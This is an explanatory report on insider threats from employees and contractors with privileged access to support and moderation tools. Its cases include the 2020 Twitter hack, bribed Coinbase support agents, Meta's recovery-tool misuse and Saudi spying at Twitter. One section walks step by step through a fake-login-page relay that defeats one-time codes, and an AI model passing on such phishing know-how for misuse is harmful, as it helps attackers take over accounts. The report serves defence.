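# Insider Threats from Staff with Privileged Access to Safety and Support Tools

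## Which staff and tools this concerns

When an automated system flags a chatbot user's message as a possible threat of violence, a reviewer at the company may read the chat and suspend the account if the user has broken the rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar procedure for ChatGPT, in which trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, pass it up for closer study or cut the user off.

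That reviewer holds privileged access, meaning permission to see or do what ordinary users and most staff cannot. The same screen might let the reviewer read a stranger's chats out of curiosity or close the account of someone they dislike, and anyone who got hold of the reviewer's login could do the same. Security specialists count both misuse by the reviewer and misuse of the reviewer's login as insider threat, which is harm that comes through the people an organisation trusts, whether or not they intend it. Support, moderation and safety staff are a special case because their ordinary work involves looking into other people's accounts and changing them.

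### What a support tool does

A support tool is an internal program, such as a moderation tool, that staff use to view or change users' accounts and content. Most companies keep theirs out of public view, but ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety software, publishes the manual for a review program called Coop. The *Coop User Guide* describes how user reports and automatic flags arrive as tasks in a queue. The reviewer clicks a button to get the oldest task, which shows the content, the account behind it, and other content from the same user. The platform chooses which actions to list beside the task, and these can include sending a warning, deleting a post or deleting the whole account. When the reviewer picks one, Coop sends an instruction to the platform's own servers, which carry it out even if the reviewer acted out of spite.

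Coop also has an investigation page that staff can use without a task from the queue. They enter the identifier of any post or account to see its details, related content and every earlier action against the user, and they can take new action from the same page. Investigators need this to trace a fraud ring from one account to the next, but an employee could also use it to pry. ROOST's *User Guide* for the newer version also lists bulk actions, which let one person act on many items at once.

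The main reason not to build a weaker tool is that reviewers would make worse decisions with it. OpenAI points out that a single message may look harmless while a pattern across several conversations does not, and that automated systems can detect a warning sign without capturing the user's intent. A reviewer who saw only the flagged sentence would ban people writing fiction and miss people with real plans to cause harm.

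Some staff must also be able to reverse bans. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is around 63,000 bans a day, far too many for people to review, so software must make most of those decisions. The company also reversed about 230 bans a day, so one corrupt reversal would not be noticeable in the daily total.

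The people who use such tools at an AI lab are its safety operations team, who review flagged use, enforce the usage rules and manage exceptions to safeguards. Job postings give a fair public picture of their day, though they describe what an employer wants done, which may differ from what staff do. The analyst in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reviews flagged content and accounts related to hacking, documents each decision, sends new or ambiguous cases to colleagues with the right expertise, and tells engineers where their detectors go wrong. The analyst in OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* uses several internal systems to handle user reports, tickets and urgent cases, and checks the quality of other people's decisions. That work runs around the clock, with night and holiday shifts. Other staff deal directly with customers and build the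 appeals process, as in OpenAI's *User Safety and Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*. Staff in all these roles read some material that is violent, sexual or highly confidential.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

An insider is an employee or contractor whom an organisation has trusted with access to its systems, data or premises. Calling someone an insider is not an accusation, and most insiders will never do any harm. Some specialists define the word differently. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work on AI, reserves it for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Since May 2023, NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, has applied it to everyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, which condenses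 Martin's textbook on the subject, accepts both meanings and asks people to state which one they intend. The choice matters in practice because a lab with 300 reviewers has 300 insiders in the broad sense, all of whom it must protect as well as watch, but may have one or none in the narrow sense, without knowing which.

The staff concerned include contractors as well as employees. OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* seeks a manager to decide how to divide review work among automation, outsourcing firms and the company's own employees. Some people with access to the tools may therefore work for another employer, which has its own hiring process and managers.

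A malicious insider knowingly misuses access. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the motives as personal gain or a grievance, often over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Staff who take bribes are malicious insiders too, even though they work with an outsider. A reviewer paid to restore a swindler's account, for example, knows that doing so is a misuse of access.

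At least one AI lab has faced a serious allegation of this sort. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The company said it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). No court has ruled on the charge, and the case was not about a support tool, but it is some evidence that insiders are a problem for AI labs as well as for banks and spy agencies.

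A careless insider does harm without meaning to. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive file to a competitor. A reviewer who shares a login to save time is negligent, while one who pastes a user's chat into the wrong internal channel has had an accident. The research summary *Malicious Insider Threats* suggests better training or procedures to address honest mistakes, and getting workers more engaged in their jobs to address negligence.

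An insider is compromised when an outsider deceives them or steals their credentials (the password or other proof used to log in) and then uses their access. CISA has no separate category for this and treats an unwitting click on a malicious link as an accident. That is reasonable for assigning blame, but it hides the main fact for people building defences, which is that a hostile outsider now has the insider's access, with a purpose and possibly some skill. Practitioners tend to keep the category separate. In Security Magazine, Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, divides incidents into intentional harm, honest mistakes and attackers taking over legitimate accounts.

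### How outsiders borrow an insider's access

Outsiders often begin by deceiving a person rather than attacking the software. This is called social engineering, and it aims to get people to hand over information or do something they should not. In phishing, the attacker sends a message that lures the victim to a harmful link or to a fake login page that captures whatever the victim types. In phone impersonation, or "vishing", the attacker calls and pretends to be someone with a right to ask, such as the company's technical support. Attackers combined a phone call with a fake login page to reach Twitter's support tools in July 2020.

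Support staff make good targets because they deal with strangers' problems all day, often under time pressure, and refusing to help feels like doing the job badly.

Multi-factor authentication is the standard defense against stolen passwords. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a small physical key that plugs into the computer, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Codes are weaker than physical keys because a caller who can trick an employee into revealing a password can often get a code the same way. Anthropic says it requires multi-factor authentication for remote access to its systems.

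Multi-factor authentication alone would not stop a malicious reviewer, who could log in with their own password and key, or a careless one who sends files to the wrong address. Background checks may screen out applicants with a history of fraud, but they don't make an honest employee harder to fool on the telephone. Training reduces mistakes and may help people recognise a false caller, but it is unlikely to stop an employee who is willing to take a bribe.

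CREST states that no single process or technology can ever be an adequate defence, in practice or in principle. It argues, rather abstractly, that insider risk emerges from a complex system of people and circumstances that adapt to whatever the defender does. Martin and Mercer concede that many established personnel security practices have only a limited basis in evidence, so readers should not take the rule as a measured result. But the definitions of the three kinds of insider largely support it, because the kinds differ in who is acting and what that person wants, and most controls test for only one of those.

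### Limiting what any one person can do

Some protections work regardless of the kind of insider. One is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their present task needs. The definition in *least privilege*, from the US standards institute NIST, also covers programs that act for a user. The principle reduces the damage equally whether the insider is a corrupt employee, a clumsy one or a thief with a stolen login, though it doesn't prevent betrayal or mistakes.

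Coop's user roles show the idea in software. An external moderator can only review tasks and cannot see past decisions. An ordinary moderator sees only the queues that a manager has opened to them, and never the child-safety cases. Anthropic says that employees cannot by default read users' conversations in its consumer products. Unless a user has agreed to share conversations as feedback, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read them, when they need to do so to enforce the usage policy. This is the company's own account, so it is weak evidence of how well the rules are followed.

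Broad access is riskier than it used to be. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which is based on interviews with people familiar with the company, describes one large store of code where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. According to a court filing cited in the report, the engineer arrested in October had used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A good search assistant makes it easy for staff to use any access that their company forgot to remove.

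For safety reviewers, though, least privilege only goes so far. The minimum that the task requires is still a stranger's private conversation.

Separation of duties, which means that no one person controls the whole of a sensitive process, addresses part of the remaining risk. Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains that a wrongdoer then has to find an accomplice. Involving a second person also catches honest errors. In Coop's appeals procedure, one moderator suspends the user and a different one decides whether the suspension stands. The US federal control catalogue, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces, applies the principle to security staff: those who administer access should not also administer the audit, because they could grant themselves a power and then remove the record of using it.

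Administrators are usually the weak point. ROOST gives Coop's administrators every permission in the system, including control over other people's roles. Any separation of permissions among moderators doesn't restrict administrators, so a lab has to supply that check from outside the tool.

### When an organisation can act

Martin and Mercer describe the purpose of personnel security as making sure that people with access are trustworthy and stay so. They sort its measures largely by timing. Pre-trust measures come before the organisation decides to trust someone, and include confirming identity, checking criminal records and work history, and perhaps looking for large debts or ties to hostile groups. In-trust measures apply while the person holds access, and include monitoring for unusual behaviour and giving colleagues a confidential way to raise a concern. The third part of their model,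 which they call foundations, is the governance and culture that support the other measures.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders, in the narrow sense of people who betray trust, turned harmful only after they had joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, even perfect screening of applicants would miss most of them. Known cases may underrepresent infiltrators, though, because they include only people who were caught, and a well-prepared infiltrator is likely to stay hidden. RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* notes that governments use "vetting" for the whole range of measures before and after recruitment, while most other people mean only the screening of applicants, so an organisation that says it vets its staff may have checked them only once, years ago.

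Pre-trust and in-trust measures do not cover what happens after trust ends, whether the person has left or betrayed it, but other guidance does. The Canadian government's *Resilience to Insider Risk* sets out a screening life-cycle from before employment to departure. Both CISA and NPSA count former staff as insiders, because people keep what they know when they leave. CISA added material on employees who leave on bad terms when it revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

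With support tools, this last stage mostly means removing access promptly. On the day somebody leaves or comes under serious suspicion, an administrator has to close their accounts, end any open sessions and take back their keys. If an account stays open, the former employee or anyone who has stolen the password can use it, and it no longer has an owner who might notice something odd. The administrator also has to remove access that people no longer need when they change jobs within the company. Martin and Mercer describe how employees accumulate access over the years because nobody cancels their old rights when they move, which security people call privilege creep. A reviewer who moved to the marketing department two years ago may still be able to open users' chats.

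## How attackers got into Twitter's support tools in July 2020

On 15 July 2020, hackers posted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and dozens of others, promising to double any money readers sent. The hackers had got into the support tool that Twitter staff used to manage users' accounts, so the account owners could not have prevented this with stronger passwords.

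The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates cryptocurrency firms, conducted the fullest investigation, on the governor's orders. Several such firms lost control of their Twitter accounts that day. The department published its *Report on the Investigation of Twitter's July 15, 2020 Cybersecurity Incident* that October, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). CNN (2020) reported that the investigators used subpoenas, witness interviews and company records, so they had better evidence than journalists could get at the time.

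### The phone calls

The attack began on the afternoon of 14 July, when one or more of the hackers phoned several Twitter employees and claimed to be from the IT help desk. The callers said they were following up on a problem the employee had reported with the VPN (virtual private network), the encrypted connection that staff at home use to reach a company's internal systems. VPN trouble had been common since Twitter moved to remote working in March because of the pandemic, so many of the employees who answered had probably had a similar problem.

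The callers had also looked up employees' job titles and duties. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports that the regulator thought the callers might have learned more about Twitter's internal workings during the calls. If so, even a failed call could have made the next one more convincing. Hank Schless of the security firm Lookout said in the same article that an employee working from home can't walk down the hall to ask whether a call is genuine.

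After persuading the employee, the caller directed them to a web page that looked identical to Twitter's VPN login page and had a similar address. The hackers controlled the page and could see whatever the employee typed.

### How a false page defeats a one-time code

The hackers got around Twitter's multi-factor authentication by logging in to the real site while the employee was logging in to the false one:

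1. The employee types a username and password into the false page.
2. A hacker immediately types the same details into the real page.
3. The real site accepts the password and asks for the second proof, which may be a code from the employee's phone or a tap on a prompt that appears there.
4. The employee, who is trying to log in and expects this request, types the code into the false page or approves the prompt.
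5. The hacker copies the code across, or simply waits for the approval, and the real site lets the hacker in.

Accounts of the attack differ on the fourth step. IT World Canada describes codes that the hackers copied from one page to the other, while the regulator's report, as quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*, describes a notification that some employees approved. Both methods prove that the right person has the right phone, but not that the person is looking at the right website. Making the code expire after 30 seconds doesn't help much, because the hacker uses it within a few seconds.

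### From an ordinary account to the support tool

The first employee whose account the hackers took over had no access to the support tool. The hackers used that person's login to browse Twitter's internal websites, where they found pages explaining how to reach other internal applications. On 15 July they targeted employees who did have access. Some of these employees worked in a department that answered court orders and content removal requests, and wrote and enforced the rules against abusive behaviour. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalent would be the safety operations team.

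The hackers persuaded four employees to give up their login details, according to Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (2020). The regulator found no evidence that anyone at Twitter had knowingly helped, which makes the four compromised insiders rather than malicious ones. At the time, however, some of the hackers told a journalist that they had paid an employee, and members of forums that trade stolen accounts had boasted for years of having contacts inside Twitter. The boasts are weak evidence, because a seller of stolen accounts has an obvious reason to make them. Graham Clark, the 17-year-old who led the attack, told two accomplices that he worked at Twitter and convinced them by changing the settings of one accomplice's account, according to The Record's *Teenage Twitter hacker pleads guilty, will serve 3 years in prison*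 (2021).

The hackers could use the tool to change the email address on an account, start a password reset, log in as the owner and tweet. Multi-factor authentication on the account did not stop them, because a support tool has to be able to override it for people who are locked out after losing their phones.

The hackers first took short, old usernames, often a single word or letter, which collectors buy with bitcoin. They posted screenshots of the internal tool to show off. One customer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for access to one account. The hackers then moved on to accounts with Twitter's blue badge, which showed that the company had verified the owner's identity. They took over a cryptocurrency trader's account first, then those of cryptocurrency exchanges, and finally those of celebrities and politicians with millions of followers.

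### What the hackers took

The hackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private message inboxes of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). Twitter had first reported up to eight downloads. It described the 130 accounts only as "targeted", and its figures don't show that the hackers gained control of all of them, though some press reports describe all 130 as compromised.

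The hackers collected a little over $118,000 in bitcoin. A British judge later gave the amount as 12.86 bitcoin, which arrived in 426 transfers (Hill (2025), in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors*), so the average payment was less than $300. The total would probably have been higher if cryptocurrency exchanges had not blocked transfers to the hackers' addresses. Customers of three of these exchanges still lost about $22,000.

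For an AI lab, the hackers' access to 36 inboxes, including that of an elected official in the Netherlands, is more worrying than the $118,000 they took. The exchanges could block payments, but nobody could undo the exposure of private messages. A chatbot account has no followers, so few people would fall for a scam posted from one, but it may hold years of private conversations.

Twitter ended the attack by cutting off access to its internal systems. It also stopped many users from tweeting or changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Most of these users had nothing to do with the attack. Twitter said it took these steps to keep the hackers from spreading the scam and seizing more accounts while it investigated.

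### The prosecutions

Clark pleaded guilty to fraud charges in Florida in March 2021 and accepted three years in prison followed by three years of probation, the maximum under the state's law for youthful offenders. Police had also arrested two alleged accomplices, Mason Sheppard, 19, and Nima Fazeli, 22.

O'Connor received a five-year prison sentence in June 2023 for crimes that went well beyond the Twitter attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* (2023), he had also stalked and threatened a minor, broken into TikTok and Snapchat accounts, and helped steal about $794,000 in cryptocurrency from a New York company in 2019. That theft relied on SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over the victim's phone number. SIM swapping played no part in the Twitter attack, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023).

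In November 2025 the British court ordered the recovery of cryptocurrency worth about £4.1 million that O'Connor had controlled. The Twitter scam brought in only a small fraction of that sum, and investigators traced most of the money to transfers in February and March 2020, months before the attack. Hill could make the order without linking the money to any particular crime.

### How many people could use the tool

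Within ten days of the attack, two former employees told Reuters that as of earlier in 2020, more than 1,000 people, including contractors at outside firms such as Cognizant, could change account settings and hand control to others. Twitter declined to comment on the figure (Menn, Paul and Satter (2020), in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*). The regulator later found that over 1,000 employees had access to the internal tools for maintaining accounts, supporting users, reviewing content and handling reports of rule-breaking. Twitter said it strictly limited access to people with a valid business reason. Both statements can be true, since a company with a lot of support work can have valid reasons to give 1,000 people access.

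Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Reuters that this sounded like too many people with access. He thought Twitter should have divided staff responsibilities, limited each person's access to match, and required more than one person to agree to the most sensitive changes. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, suggested two-person approval for changes to key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers.

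After a departing employee briefly deactivated Donald Trump's account in 2017, Twitter let far fewer people manage the accounts of national leaders. Menn and colleagues suggest this could explain why the hackers took Biden's account but not Trump's. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case, and nobody has shown that the hackers tried to take Trump's account and failed.

### What the regulator blamed

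The regulator concluded that Twitter's access controls and security monitoring were inadequate. It criticised the company for having no chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting its systems, for the seven months before the attack. It also found that Twitter had added no significant safeguards after March 2020 to offset the risks of remote working (ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*).

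The first of these findings explains the most. Better access controls would have limited what the hackers could do with a stolen login, and better monitoring might have caught them while they were still selling usernames. The difference a security chief would have made is harder to judge. The post had been empty for only seven months, and a company is unlikely to give 1,000 people access to a tool in that time and then revoke it all over the next seven months.

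The regulator also used the attack to argue for new laws and a dedicated overseer of large social media platforms, which gave it some reason to make the failings look bad. It judged Twitter by the cybersecurity rules it set for financial firms, which did not apply to Twitter. But Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had already conceded the main points to investors in July, when he said the company "fell behind" both in protecting employees from social engineering and in restricting its internal tools.

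### Would more training have stopped it?

More staff training is sensible, but I think the evidence from Twitter supports a smaller role for it than it usually gets in the lessons drawn from the attack. Cooley calls regular training in spotting phishing critical, and Schless advises companies to teach employees to check the identity of anyone who claims to be from an internal team.

Some of the employees the hackers called became suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team, as employees are trained to do. The attack still succeeded because the hackers could keep calling until someone believed them.

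If each person has a chance *p* of being fooled, and the hackers call *n* people, the chance that they fool at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in five would fall for the call and the hackers try 20 people. Their chance of success is about 99%. If excellent training cuts the failure rate to one in 20, their chance of success is still about 64%, or about 95% if they call 60 people.

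This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently and that nobody raises the alarm. Training could help most by getting employees to raise it. The calls began on the afternoon of 14 July, but the hackers did not target employees with access to the support tool until the next day, so a prompt warning to all staff might have stopped them. TechTarget points out that the regulator did not specify what the fraud team did with the reports, so it is unclear whether Twitter missed that chance. Teaching employees to report calls does little good unless someone is ready to act on the reports.

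The regulator found that the tools allowed the hackers to take over any Twitter user's account, so one session under the login of an employee with the right access was enough to do serious harm. Cutting the number of such employees from 1,000 to 50 would have given the hackers fewer people to call and Twitter fewer people to equip with stronger logins and watch closely, although it would not have made those 50 harder to fool.

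Two-person approval would also have helped, but the hackers might still have gotten around it. They deceived four employees, and with two stolen logins that both had the right access, they could have requested a change from one and approved it from the other. The rule works much better when a fake login page cannot capture the second person's login.

### What Twitter changed

Twitter first cut access to its internal tools sharply and warned users to expect slower answers to support requests and reports of abusive tweets. For a time, users could not download their own data. The regulator noted that Twitter kept the number of employees with access lower afterwards, even though this slowed some work. Some of the earlier access had therefore been useful, and a lab that makes similar cuts should expect longer queues or hire more reviewers.

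In September 2020 Twitter said it had also tightened the checks on staff with access and that it required a specific justification for looking at customer data. It was expanding its detection of suspicious logins and had added two compulsory training courses for people who could see non-public information. It hired a new chief information security officer that month.

Of Twitter's changes, the move to physical security keys most directly addressed the false login page. A key's response works only for the genuine web address, so a hacker who captures it on a false page cannot use it on the real one. By October 2021 Twitter had made the keys compulsory for all employees, after a switch that took less than three months (Tech Newsday's *Twitter Employees Required To Use Security Keys After Hack* (2021)). Each employee received two keys, one as a backup, according to InfoQ (2021).

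Twitter also had reason to worry about malicious insiders, who are not stopped by security keys. In 2019, US prosecutors had accused a former employee of searching user records for the Saudi government. Former staff told Reuters that the company had since improved its logging, but logs help prevent harm only if alarms or regular reviews alert someone to suspicious entries.

### Zatko's disclosure

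In November 2020 Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a security researcher known as Mudge, to lead its security. It dismissed him in January 2022. That summer he sent US authorities a whistleblower disclosure, which became public in August. Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its production environment, the live systems and user data behind the service, and that the company did not adequately log who entered it or what they did there. He also accused Twitter of violating a US Federal Trade Commission order.

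Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his disclosure a false narrative full of inaccuracies. It said engineering and product staff could access the production environment only with a specific business justification.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Zatko had lost his job, and Twitter was defending its reputation while trying to hold Elon Musk to an agreement to buy the company. But Zatko had been well placed to know about access and logging, and he repeated his main allegations under oath to a US Senate committee in September 2022.

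His claims mostly concern a different way to reach the same information, so even if he was right, they do not show that Twitter undid its repairs to the support tool. An engineer with access to the live databases might read a user's messages without opening the support tool, bypassing the limits Twitter had added to it. A lab could make the same mistake by restricting the interface its reviewers use while leaving the stored chats open to hundreds of engineers.

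Twitter's reply also largely failed to address the complaint about logging. Without adequate logs, the company could not have checked whether engineers followed the rule requiring a business justification.

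## How staff have misused support and moderation tools themselves

The hackers who attacked Twitter in July 2020 tricked employees into giving up their logins. Other outsiders have paid staff to use support and moderation tools for them, and some employees have misused the tools with no outsider involved. The motive in most publicly known cases was money, service to a foreign state, grievance or curiosity, though it can be hard to say which applied to a particular person.

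### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, a US company that lets people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, outsources part of its customer support. In 2017 it began using TaskUs, a Texas firm with a service centre in Indore, India, according to *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Support agents could open customers' records to answer questions, and criminals offered some agents cash to copy information from those records.

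Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) lists the data the criminals got, including names, home addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances, transaction histories and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The agents could not see passwords or move anyone's money, but someone who knows a customer's balance and latest transactions is easy to believe. The criminals contacted customers, posing as Coinbase, and persuaded some of them to hand over their cryptocurrency.

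An AI lab should therefore be cautious about treating view-only access as harmless. A reviewer who can read chats but not change anything may still learn about a user's illness, affair or business plans, which a criminal could use for blackmail or fraud.

The fullest account of the bribery comes from a lawsuit that customers brought against TaskUs. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the complaint alleges that one agent in Indore began stealing data in September 2024 and photographed as many as 200 customer accounts in a day. The criminals allegedly paid $200 a picture. When TaskUs caught her, her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that some team leaders and operations managers took part.

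TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. It also says the criminals targeted Coinbase's own employees and other outsourcing firms. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had succeeded at some of those other firms.

TaskUs agents in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source who spoke to Weiss and Roberts. At the alleged rate of $200 a picture, one picture would have earned an agent about a third of a month's wages, and 200 pictures in a day would have earned $40,000, or more than five years' wages. The average payment was probably lower, because paying $200 for each customer affected would have cost the criminals about $14 million, a large sum for a gang to spend before it had stolen anything.

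Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low pay makes support agents the weakest point in the chain. Coinbase responded in part by opening a support centre in the United States. Better pay may well help, but it can't be the main defence against bribes of this size. At the alleged rate, even an agent earning ten times the Indian wage could have made about half a year's pay in one day.

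Photographing a screen also defeats many of the usual controls that stop data leaving a company. The agent does not download a file or send an email, so software that looks for unusual downloads or attachments finds nothing. Because the main electronic trace is that the agent opened the record, logging views and limiting how many records an agent can open are more useful here than banning copying.

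A person claiming to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that the group belonged to "the Comm", a loose network of mostly young English-speaking criminals. He said his team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to others who were skilled at deceiving customers. His account would be weak evidence on its own, but he also supplied screenshots of emails with Coinbase's security team, and Coinbase did not deny that they were authentic.

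### What Coinbase knew, and when

On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email demanding $20 million to keep the theft quiet. It refused to pay and announced the theft four days after receiving the email. It also offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* records that Coinbase's lawyers told the state the breach affected 69,461 people, happened on 26 December 2024 and was discovered on 11 May 2025. Other accounts, including one from Coinbase itself, cast doubt on those dates. In its filing with the US financial regulator, Coinbase (2025) said its security monitoring had caught support staff viewing data without a business need "in the previous months". A Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal (2025) cited six people who said Coinbase had known since January of a leak at the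 outsourcing firm. Molly White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry, reported that security researchers also disputed the December date.

| Date | What is said to have happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | An agent in Indore begins stealing records | The customers' lawsuit against TaskUs |
| 26 December 2024 | The breach occurs | Coinbase, in its notice to Maine |
| January 2025 | TaskUs catches an agent photographing her screen, and Coinbase hears of it at once | Former TaskUs employees and another source, speaking to Reuters |
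| January 2025 | TaskUs dismisses 226 staff in Indore who worked for Coinbase | TaskUs |
| 7 to 10 February 2025 | Dates appear in a leaked customer record | Security researchers whom White quotes |
| 11 May 2025 | Coinbase receives the ransom demand and recognises a single campaign | Coinbase |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Coinbase could have learned of individual thefts in January and realized only in May that they were connected, as it told the regulator. It said it had dismissed the people involved at the time, increased its fraud monitoring and warned customers whose information they might have taken. TaskUs says it immediately reported the two thieves on its staff.

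If the February record is genuine, somebody was still copying data after TaskUs had caught its agent and sent more than 200 people home. The researchers believe several insiders had access over a long period, but they published only a small piece of one customer's record, so outsiders can't tell where it came from.

By its own account, Coinbase caught several insiders but still learned the extent of the theft from the thieves. An organisation that catches one bribed agent has good reason to suspect others, because whoever paid that agent probably approached nearby colleagues too.

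### What the Coinbase case has cost so far

Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. According to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), the company paid $311.2 million in cash during 2025 for voluntary customer reimbursements and direct legal costs. That is about $4,500 for each person whose data the agents took, although many of them probably lost nothing. Lawsuits and government investigations were continuing, so the total may rise.

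Police in Hyderabad have arrested at least one former agent. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, thanked them on 26 December 2025 and said there were "more still to come" (The Week, 2025). In December 2026 US prosecutors charged a Bronx man with stealing more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase users by posing as the company's support staff (Waqas, 2026, *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*). The method is the same, but the charge alone is not evidence that he used the records copied in India, because fraudsters can impersonate Coinbase without insiders' help.

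Customers have also sued, and in August 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2025), which groups similar federal lawsuits, brought the claims against Coinbase together before one judge in New York. TaskUs had opposed including the suit against it, but the judge said in September that the firm would be a "major participant", according to *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (Brush, 2025). In February 2026 the litigation was still at the pretrial stage, and the panel was still adding suits.

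The customers' lawyers disagree about whom to sue. Coinbase has pushed for arbitration, a private process that tends to limit damages and bad publicity, and Weiss suggests this is partly why one firm sued TaskUs instead. Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy* notes that the same complaint cites a 2022 lawsuit in which customers of the cryptocurrency company Ledger also accused TaskUs employees of stealing their data. Coinbase reimbursed the victims in this case, and an AI lab that outsources its reviews should expect its users to blame the lab, whatever the contract says.

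### Selling account recovery at Meta

The criminals wanted information from Coinbase, but they wanted staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to use a tool that changes who controls an account.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for misusing an internal recovery system. The system, which staff called Oops (short for Online Operations), let them file requests to restore locked-out users' accounts. Meta meant it for special cases such as public figures, business partners, and employees' friends and relatives, but some workers had taken thousands of dollars in bribes to put requests through for strangers. Several of those involved were contractors who worked as security guards at Meta's offices.

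The newspaper reported that the system handled about 50,000 requests in 2020, more than twice as many as three years earlier. A few dozen paid favours are hard to spot among so many requests, particularly when the tool's legitimate purpose was to do favours for people employees knew.

Demand came partly from ordinary users. People who had lost an Instagram account, and perhaps the business they ran on it, often couldn't reach a person at the company, so middlemen offered to recover the account for a fee. Some customers were the rightful owners and others were hijackers, but a corrupt worker had little reason to check which. AI labs could create a similar market if wrongly banned users have to wait weeks for an appeal. Faster appeals would take away many of the honest customers but wouldn't deter swindlers who know they deserved their bans.

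Meta has not published how long each worker's misuse lasted or how much it cost the owners of hijacked accounts. The company investigated the misuse internally, and the public learned of it only from the newspaper.

### Two Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

From 2013 to 2015, Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East from its San Francisco headquarters (Collins (2026), in *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand*). According to the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), he used his access to give a senior Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on Twitter, and the official wired him $300,000.

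US prosecutors charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, in 2019. He was an engineer who helped keep the site running, a job that did not require him to look up individual users. Prosecutors alleged that between May and November 2015 he viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudi government. Such data can include the email address, phone number and internet address behind an account, which may be enough to identify an anonymous critic. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him and put him on leave. He has never stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

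Abouammo's case shows that motives overlap. The Saudi government wanted to find its critics, but Abouammo was paid and need not have cared about its politics. His case differs from Coinbase mainly in who bought the information. A criminal gang has to recover the cost of its bribes, so it looks for victims with money, while a government can spend $300,000 on two targets who have none. Security staff who watch only for fraud might therefore miss a reviewer who opens a few accounts belonging to journalists or exiles.

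Twitter does not seem to have discovered Alzabarah through its own monitoring. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him in late 2015, when the alleged lookups had been going on for about six months.

The damage fell on the users, and no dollar figure exists for it. A Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical Twitter account. His family believes that the stolen data exposed him, but no court has established that link.

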